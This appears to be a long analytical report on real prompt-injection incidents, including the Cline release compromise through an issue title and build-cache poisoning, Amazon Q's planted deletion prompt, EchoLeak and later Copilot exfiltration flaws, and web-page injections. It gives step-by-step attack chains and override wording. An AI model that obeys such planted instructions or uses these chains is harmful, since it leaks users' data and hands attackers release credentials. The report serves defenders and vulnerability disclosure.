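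NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document, assumed that the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. Auer reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) recounts. When reviewers ask about the text, the organisers have told them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may blame the authors.

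Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools. The trap may not work for long. If developers train their models to ignore hidden instructions in documents, they will both protect reviewers from dishonest authors and disable the conferences' trap.

### Hidden text in job applications

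Recruitment has much better data on how often people hide text. The 1% estimate that Mintz cites comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), which examined 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ, the oldest from 2019. The researchers' detector found text that was tiny, camouflaged or nearly invisible when displayed, then used a language model to classify each passage as manipulation or accident. It flagged 2,030 CVs. Manual checks suggested roughly 86% of its detections were correct, and the errors were mostly decorative text and leftovers from file conversion.

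Zhang and colleagues call the 1% a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. There is little evidence on how many it missed. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that two detectors had both passed, but that result is consistent with hidden text in up to about 3% of passed CVs, three times the prevalence they measured.

In the study's two collections, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged CVs contained no command. About 140 CVs contained an explicit instruction, or one in 1,400 of all the CVs examined.

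The other CVs most often hid lists of skills, a practice that probably had nothing to do with language models when it began. Applicants were trying to fool keyword searches. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% before AI screening became common. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

Hidden keywords may also work better than commands. Many screening systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, then score the fields. A command to hire the applicant doesn't fit any field and may be discarded, but a false qualification counts toward the score. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of the hidden text affected hiring, so these cases too are only attempts. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar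 and few others used it, but stopped helping once it became widespread.

### What counts as an injection

Zhang and colleagues count all 2,030 CVs as prompt injections. But if prompt injection means making a model follow an attacker's instructions, most of them do not qualify. A model that finds ten years of programming experience in white text and gives the applicant a high score is still doing what the employer asked, but with bad information. Hiding such text is closer to evasion. Under this narrower definition, the measured rate of prompt injection in CVs falls from about 1% to less than 0.1%.

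The type of hidden text also affects which defence to buy. In a test on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text, two general-purpose injection detectors found only 5 and 7 of those 100. Both look mainly for commands, and without formatting, a hidden skill looks the same as a visible one. Comparing the extracted text with what a person sees on the page, as Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends for court filings, works for both hidden commands and hidden skills.

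Defining the attack by concealment would exclude a method that needs no hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) used AI to reword papers' abstracts without changing the science. On a 10-point scale, the strongest version of the method raised the acceptance rating by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. This version took about five minutes and cost a dollar per paper. The new abstracts are fully visible and contain no command, so ICML's rule on hidden prompts does not cover them. A rule against such rewording would be hard to write, because authors have always polished their abstracts to please human reviewers.

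## The Cline release compromise of February 2026

Software projects also use language models to read submissions from the public. On 17 February 2026, an intruder used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. The theft very probably began with the title of a bug report, which contained instructions that an AI agent followed.

Cline's developers keep their code in a repository, or project folder, on the website GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025 the developers added an AI agent to read, sort and answer new issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs on temporary machines. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the settings let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue, and let the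 agent run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer.

### From an issue title to the release credentials

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and explained in *Clinejection* (2026) how a single issue could lead to a malicious release.

The triage job pasted each issue's title into Claude's instructions. An attacker could write a title that looked like an error message and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Packages can contain scripts that run automatically during installation, so Claude would run the attacker's code without seeing it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the instruction every time. As Snyk explained in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a change made in anyone's fork (personal copy) of a GitHub project can be reached through the original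 project's address. The request therefore seemed to be for Cline's own code.

This alone gained the attacker little, because the temporary machine could not change Cline's code and had no release credentials. It could read the code and edit issues, and it shared a build cache with the jobs that published Cline's nightly test releases. A build cache stores files, mostly third-party libraries, so that jobs don't have to download them every time. On GitHub, any job on a project's main branch can add files to the cache, even if the job doesn't need the cache.

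The triage job could not overwrite or delete files already in the cache. But GitHub discards the least recently used files once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could add junk until the genuine libraries were removed, then store altered ones under the same names. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once every 24 hours. After that it cleared the excess immediately, so an attacker could finish the swap within minutes, in one run of the triage job. Khan had already published Cacheract, a tool that automates the process.

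At about 02:00 UTC each night, the release jobs loaded their libraries from the cache. An altered library would run inside jobs that held three publishing tokens, which work like passwords. One was for npm, the public registry where Cline publishes its command-line program. The others were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, stores that distribute Cline's code editor extension. Cline used these tokens for test releases, but they worked for ordinary releases too. This was because the two stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

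### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

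Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked its work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose writer claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the claim, and on 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users did not need to do anything. Cline later said it had not revoked the npm token. The company had a specific warning six days before the token was used.

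At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a user account had published it by hand, without the signed record of origin that came with earlier releases. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and revoked the right token the same day. The bad version appeared at 3:26 a.m. in California, which may explain some of the delay.

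### How the intruder got the token

Cline confirms that the intruder used the exposed npm token. The evidence on how the intruder got it is good but circumstantial.

The best evidence comes from Michael Bargury, a security researcher who searched GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue, number 8904, which an account called "glthub-actions" (with an "l" in place of the "i" in "github") had opened on 28 January. The issue's title contained a prompt injection closely matching Khan's. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

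Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract. The anonymous email followed, and the release came a week after that. The email's mention of OpenVSX suggests that the credentials came from the nightly release jobs, which held both npm and OpenVSX credentials. Someone who had found a stray npm token on a developer's laptop would have had no particular reason to hold an OpenVSX credential as well.

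The public evidence does not establish every step of the attack. Nobody has published a log of Claude running the command in issue 8904, and the script that the command pointed to is no longer on GitHub. The failed jobs are evidence that somebody tampered with the cache, but they don't identify the person or prove that any token leaked during those runs. Before the bad release, Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker got in through the triage agent, though it was "the most obvious path". Khan later said only that whoever published the release had "presumably" exploited the same flaw. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do with an issue title and does not mention issue 8904.

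Bargury is more confident than this evidence allows. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, an earlier post on the investigation, calls the issue the "confirmed" way in. Bargury also dates the credential theft to the minute the issue was opened, although the attack needed a nightly release job and the next one was due almost a day later. The notes from Bargury's session with Raptor, an AI investigation tool, were published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026) and leave open whether the owner of "glthub-actions" published version 2.3.0 or somebody else had obtained the tokens.

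Prompt injection is still by far the most likely explanation. Someone tried the injection on the real repository days before the release jobs showed signs of tampering, and under any other explanation that timing would be a coincidence. The case therefore counts as a realised attack, although its first step is inferred.

The dates also undermine a common account that Khan's publication gave the attacker the idea, since issue 8904 predates the disclosure by 12 days. Snyk wrote that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the triage job by then. Anyone who got in that way did so before Khan went public. Bargury's explanation is that the attacker had been watching Khan's GitHub activity. Khan's test copy of the repository was public, and anyone could read the trial issues in it from 2 January. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had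 been public "until recently", and has said in a note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* that the testing took place only on a copy. A private copy would have been safer, although the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration.

Nobody has identified the intruder. Bargury suspects a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards, because the same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. The harmless payload fits that theory, but a researcher could have proved that the token worked without changing the software on strangers' computers.

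### Four thousand downloads

The best-known headline about the case, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), came from grith, a company preparing to launch a security product for AI coding agents. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, repeated the headline and wrote of "4,000 installations". The number comes from Likhith, who reported about 4,000 downloads.

The number of downloads can differ from the number of computers affected. It can be too high, because a build server that reinstalls Cline on every run adds to the count each time, as does a scanner that fetches every new package to inspect it. It can also be too low, because a company that keeps its own copy of a package may pass one download on to many computers. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives Cline's total for the 30 days to 17 February as 418,545 downloads,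 an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. So 4,000 is roughly Cline's normal traffic for the time the bad version was available, from whatever mix of people and automated systems normally downloads it. Some of the downloads did reach real computers. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations of the added program that day, but gave no count (The Hacker News, 2026).

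"Compromised" is also a strong word for what happened to those machines. The altered version had one extra instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Cline found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous package.

Likhith warned that OpenClaw's background service, which accepts commands, would give an attacker lasting access. But Plate found that the altered package neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions older than 2026.1.29, but this should not have mattered because the instruction specified the latest version. Plate's assessment is more convincing. Still, Cline goes too far in saying that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk", because a program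 with that much access is a risk on any computer whose owner doesn't know it is there.

The intruder could have done much more damage. Cline had announced five million installations of its products, and many editors update their extensions automatically. If the tokens were stolen when the nightly jobs failed, the intruder may have held working tokens for both extension stores for about a week before Cline replaced them. Cline says it checked every release from 21 December to 17 February on all four of its distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version.

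### What Cline changed

Cline announced the following changes after the attack. The last was still in progress when it published the post-mortem.

| Change | Link it would have broken |
|---|---|
| Remove the AI triage jobs, and give any future automation read-only access and no shell | From the issue title to running code |
| Stop using the shared cache in jobs that handle release credentials | From the triage job to the release jobs |
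| Publish to npm only through an approved GitHub job, with no long-lived tokens | From the stolen token to the release on 17 February |
| Test that an old credential has stopped working, instead of trusting a management page | The failed replacement of the npm token |
| Set deadlines for answering security reports, and monitor the inbox | The five weeks in which nobody answered Khan |

The npm change uses trusted publishing, in which a GitHub job proves its identity to npm and receives a short-lived credential. According to grith, Cline had not been using this method, but Likhith and Plate both found signs of it in legitimate releases. Cline's mistake was to leave the old kind of token working alongside it.

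grith argues that this change alone would have prevented the attack. It would have made a token stolen around the start of February useless on the 17th. It might not stop an attacker whose code is running inside the release job, since that code may be able to publish by the approved route while the job lasts. Keeping the shared cache out of release jobs closes that path, so Cline needed both changes.

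Responding to Khan's reports would have taken Cline less work than dealing with the compromise. The first report arrived 27 days before issue 8904, and the eventual fix took half an hour.

Khan had also advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under separate names and accounts, so that someone who stole a nightly token could not use it to publish a release to ordinary users. Cline's list does not include this step, though the company says it is reviewing all its automation credentials.

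Cline itself concluded that letting a model use a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is close to David C's rule of thumb for limiting a model's privileges, and the cache shows why that rule is hard to apply. The triage job had very limited formal permissions, but it still had a route to the release credentials through the cache, a storage feature that it did not even use.

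### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Seven months earlier, an intruder had used an ordinary credential to put a prompt with instructions for the customer's AI assistant inside an official release of another coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The Cline attacker instead got in through an AI agent, and the payload was an ordinary install command.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the break-in to an overly permissive GitHub token in the extension's build settings. The intruder used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. Someone claiming responsibility told 404 Media that a code contribution submitted on 13 July had led to "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’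 prompt* (2025) repeats this account and dates the release to 17 July.

The planted prompt told the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, including stored data and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. AWS withdrew the version, replaced the credentials and released version 1.85.0.

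The intruder altered a released product, but this was only an attempted attack on an AI system because the prompt never took effect. The figure of more than 964,000 installations in news reports was the extension's total since launch, so it overstates how many people received version 1.84.0.

In both the Amazon and Cline compromises, the company's own release process delivered the intruder's change to users. Amazon's customers escaped harm because the intruder made a mistake, while Cline's escaped it because of the payload the intruder chose.

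### Other agents in build systems

Ten days after the Cline release, an attacker tried and failed to use prompt injection on a triage agent at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. The attacker used a GitHub account called "hackerbot-claw", which described itself as an autonomous AI agent. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is a first-hand account of the attack.

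On 27 February the account opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main product. In both, it told the triage agent, which also ran on Claude, to ignore its instructions. In one it asked the agent to label every open issue, and in the other to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude identified both as manipulation and carried on with its work.

The same account had more success that morning with a much older method that involved no language model. In another Datadog repository, an automated script copied the names of changed files straight into a shell command. The attacker submitted a file whose name was itself a command, and it ran on the second try. The attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch, but Datadog's rules stopped automated jobs from altering the main code or approving changes, and the job held no important secrets. Across the wider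 campaign, the account ran its own code in five of seven target repositories, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the triage job "was not vulnerable to prompt injection", but two failed attempts are weak evidence for that. They themselves cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 tries has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against the smaller Sonnet 4.5. The Datadog injections were also crude, openly ordering the model to disregard everything it had been told, while Khan's title resembled a routine error message. A better reason for confidence is Datadog's finding that even a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

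Microsoft (2026) observed other injection attempts in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors. One attacker hid an instruction in a comment that GitHub doesn't display but the model still reads, much like the white text in the Brazilian petitions. Another seemed to be testing injections on a copy of a large documentation project. Microsoft does not report that any of these attempts worked.

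Researchers have shown that Cline's mistake was common. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found that Anthropic's own example for issue triage used the setting that opens the agent to any GitHub user, although Anthropic had described the setting as risky in its documentation. RyotaK also found a way around the normal restriction on who could start the agent. An attacker could then have made Claude reveal the temporary credentials that a job uses to prove its identity, and used them to alter the repository. Because Anthropic's repository for the tool had a similar job, the attacker could have spread malicious code to every project that relied on the tool. RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic fixed the related problems in several rounds, lasting until April.

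GitHub's Agentic Workflows had a comparable weakness. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how an issue opened in an organisation's public repository could make the workflows disclose data from that organisation's private repositories.

The closest parallel to Cline came in November 2026. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started with an agent that suggests labels for issues in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. A prompt injection let them run code inside the sandbox meant to contain the agent. They then escaped the sandbox, poisoned the build cache and gained control over what OpenAI could publish to npm as Codex, a package with millions of downloads a month. The attack was a demonstration, and they published it with OpenAI's permission. Cline's post-mortem had described the same route, from an issue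 through a shared cache to a release, nine months earlier.

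## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Like Cline's triage agent, it reads text from strangers, because anyone can email an employee. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that one email from outside an organisation could make Copilot send out private data, even if the recipient never opened it. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft completed its fix in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June.

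Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Under both ratings, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet, without an account and without the victim doing anything.

### From an unread email to a leak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches everything the employee can read, picks out passages that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), from Aim Labs, describes how an attacker could exploit it.

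Copilot first had to find the attacker's email in a search. An email about one subject would match only questions about that subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on many routine office topics. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the victim still had to ask Copilot something.

Microsoft's classifier was meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. It missed the EchoLeak email because the researchers wrote the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ordinary business email is full of instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch this message would probably also block a lot of legitimate mail.

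The model then followed the instructions in the email and wrote the most sensitive information in its input into a web address. The attack could leak the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved, but not the rest of the mailbox. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use data that the text's sender has no right to see. This is an example of the confused deputy problem that David C describes.

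The data still needed a way out, since Copilot could not send email itself. Its answers could contain images, though, and a browser loads an image by sending a request to the image's address. If the address contains a secret, the owner of that website receives the secret. Microsoft had two defences against this, and both failed:

- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing them.
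- The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws on public material, the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

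Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal documents, checking the model's output and tightening the list of approved sites. They include a table of which measures would stop which step of the attack. They refer to "our tests" but also say they ran no experiments, so the table is informed opinion. In it they favour controls on outgoing requests, which makes sense because those controls still work after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

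Simon Willison, a software developer, reaches a similar conclusion in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*. He expects leaks wherever a system combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox needs the first two, so the third is the easiest to remove.

### A demonstration often listed as an attack

Ravia wrote that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reported Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached user data. As far as anyone has shown, EchoLeak was only a demonstration by researchers.

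Many descriptions make EchoLeak sound like more than a privately disclosed vulnerability. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to steal data from a working AI system, though their paper reports no malicious use and says that private disclosure prevented harm. Similarly, the OECD incident monitor's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) credits researchers with finding an earlier Copilot flaw but classifies it as a "realized" attack. In December 2026, a TechRadar headline described another set of Copilot research findings as a "campaign" by hackers (Fadilpašić, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*).

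Willison had already seen EchoLeak's basic method, hiding stolen data in a link, in a dozen products. Ravia calls EchoLeak a first only because earlier demonstrations either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or let the attacker take only certain kinds of data.

### Why the lack of known victims proves little

Without detailed records of Copilot's activity, a successful theft using EchoLeak would look like normal use. The targeted company's mail server would show a long, dull email with no malicious attachment. Its network records would show a browser loading an image from a Microsoft address, which is routine in an office that uses Microsoft software. Copilot's answer would not cite the email. To find the attack, the company would need a record of which passages Copilot had retrieved for each question and the full text of each answer, including the image addresses.

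The stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft could have checked more thoroughly than its customers. Its statement is therefore better evidence than their silence. But neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain what Microsoft searched or how far back its records went.

Some leaks would leave even less for a customer to find. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a doctored email made the agent send out data from the user's Gmail account. The researchers reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring might have no trace of it.

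The lack of known victims could mean that no attacks took place as easily as it could mean that thefts went undetected. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers strongly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than elaborate attacks on a model. An attacker who can email an employee can send a fake login page instead.

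### Later leaks in Copilot

Varonis Threat Labs found another data-theft flaw, Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307), in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. An attacker could put a prompt in a link to Copilot, which ran it as soon as the victim clicked. The attacker's server supplied the later instructions, so an investigator with only the link could not tell what the attacker had taken (Cloud Security Alliance, *Reprompt*, relaying Varonis's account). The theft continued after the victim closed the chat, and in a test the researchers obtained a user's name, location and details of past conversations (Particle.news, *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*).

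Unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt needed a click, but the victim never had to ask Copilot anything. The attacker's text arrived in place of the victim's own question, so labelling emails and documents as untrusted would not have stopped that first step.

ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) was a flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Capsule Security put instructions in a SharePoint form field, and the agent that processed the form followed them and sent data out. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* reports that a safety mechanism flagged the activity as suspicious during Capsule's tests but did not stop the data from leaving. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which an attacker could reach through the forms that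 potential customers fill in.

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which used Reprompt's delivery method against the business version of Copilot. The Next Web reported that one click on a link could expose emails, calendar entries and company files. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to catch it.

On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, *ReLeak*). Each began with an email that the victim did not need to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

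The new findings support that verdict. Even after Microsoft fixed the earlier leaks, an outsider's email could still reach the model alongside private data and direct what it did. A patch may also be narrow. When the security company Zenity tested Microsoft's fix for an earlier Copilot Studio flaw, the fix seemed mainly to block the text Zenity had used (Zenity Labs, *AgentFlayer*). Rewording the attack might get around such a fix.

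### The Grok leak and the time to a fix

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similar flaw. The security company Adversa AI found that an attacker could steal a user's chat history when the user asked Grok to summarise a doctored web page. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), Adversa told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It published its findings the next day but withheld the working attack text.

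| Flaw | Reported or found | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | About four months |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | Over four months |
| ShareLeak | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 days |
| Grok leak | June 2026 | Still working on 19 August 2026 | At least seven weeks |

On 19 August the Grok report was between seven and eleven weeks old. Microsoft had taken longer than that to fix both EchoLeak and Reprompt, so these figures do not show that xAI was slower. But Aim Labs, Varonis and Capsule published after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, while Grok's users were exposed to a published technique. Adversa said it published so that defenders could add their own protection. It also sells AI security products, so it benefits from the publicity.

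How long a fix takes depends partly on what is broken. Anthropic could act quickly, as could Cline once it stopped ignoring Khan's report, because they only had to correct a check or switch off a feature. A vendor cannot patch a model's tendency to obey instructions in a web page that way, so it has to look for other places to block the attack. Adversa's results with Google's Gemini suggest that such repairs can be gradual. The same technique had made Gemini produce content that it normally refuses to, and the technique's success rate fell sharply between June and August without reaching zero.

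### Which AI flaws vendors agree to hear about

A researcher who finds such a leak needs to know where to report it and whether the company will treat it as a security flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for bug bounty programmes and for policies that accept reports without paying the people who submit them.

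The study found no public reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). In their policies, 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection: 10 accepted reports of it and 4 ruled them out. The study reports this as a 71% acceptance rate, but the 10 policies come from fewer than 4% of the companies in the sample.

The other companies may still accept such reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched prompt injection flaws although its policy does not mention AI. Many policies also define flaws by their result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data in AI systems accepted reports of it. A researcher with a finding like EchoLeak may therefore do better to report it as data theft than as prompt injection.

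Companies were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks, which 3 policies included and 8 excluded. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason does not apply to EchoLeak, where the attacker and the victim are different people, but the second does, since prompt injection has no complete fix either. OpenAI likewise argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit bug bounties well because the company cannot fix them directly.

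Companies that pay for AI flaws usually pay their normal rates. Of the 33 programmes with public reward information, 20 used the same scale for AI flaws as for others. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 (319 in one passage of the paper) to 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, yet only about 5% of companies accepted reports about such harmful content. Security flaws, attacks and "lack of capability or robustness" together made up 29%. This figure includes ordinary failures, so it does not show how many incidents were attacks.

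Piao and colleagues see a possible mismatch between what companies ask researchers to report and what goes wrong in public. Such a mismatch is weak evidence that the companies have the wrong priorities. The database relies on press reports and volunteers, so it overrepresents visible harms, such as offensive answers, compared with flaws that companies quietly repair. A good disclosure policy should also reduce the number of security incidents, because researchers report flaws before criminals use them. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track harmful content through separate channels, but do not argue that bug bounties should cover all of it.

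They also found that policies lagged behind research. Academics published a model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The gap seems to have been shorter for prompt injection, but the evidence is weak. The study dates the first policy covering it, from the software company Asana, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, and both dates are surprising because the term did not acquire its current meaning until 2022. More than 15 companies revised their terms on AI flaws in the first eight months of 2025, so the study's totals are probably already out of date.

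## Web pages and online services that give orders to AI agents

To use EchoLeak, an attacker would have had to email someone at the target organisation, but someone who plants instructions on a web page can wait for any AI agent to read it, whether a shopping assistant, a search tool or a program that checks advertisements. Public pages are also easier to study than private email, because researchers can search web archives for typical injection phrases.

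### Google's survey of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive holds mostly static sites, including blogs, forums and comment sections. It leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login and sites that block crawlers.

A simple search for injection phrases mostly finds articles about prompt injection, so Google filtered the pages in three steps. Software picked out pages containing well-known phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it fit the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the results. An instruction in unusual wording would have failed the first step and never reached Gemini or the reviewers.

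Many of the injections were pranks, such as an invisible request to change the tone of the conversation. Some site owners asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one of their sites tried to lure agents to a page that sends an endless stream of text, presumably to waste the agents' operators' resources.

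Google called two kinds of injection "malicious", those meant to steal data and those meant to destroy it. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and its example was a site owner's experiment. The attempts to destroy data included commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. The boundary is debatable, since Google listed hidden instructions to recommend one business under search engine optimisation, even though they could cost a shopper money.

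Google repeated the scan on several monthly snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no base count, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for snapshot size. If one snapshot can hold 2 billion pages and another 3 billion, that difference could account for the whole rise.

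The survey reports no agent that obeyed these instructions. Google searched saved copies of pages, not the records of agents that visited them, so it could not have found one.

### How rare the instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted prompt injections on web pages, whether or not they were malicious. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the original matches were false alarms, such as tutorials.

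Those pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A site owner can add an instruction to every page by putting it in the site's template or in the headers, the technical information a server sends with each page. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and more than half of those were in headers. One prompt, which asked for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. If the malicious injections Google found were similarly concentrated, one person with a large site could have produced the 32% rise.

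Khodayari and colleagues also used two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought their total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates, the most common of which was a request for random numbers. About 4,000 of the prompts were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI bot, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. So a large share of the people planting instructions seem to be defending their sites against AI, and their prompts would do little harm to a user even if they worked.

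### The advertisement that told its reviewer to approve it

The most elaborate published example is a scam page reported in December 2025 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and linked to a shop. Hidden text told an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve this one. The text claimed that new instructions had replaced the system's old ones and that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement.

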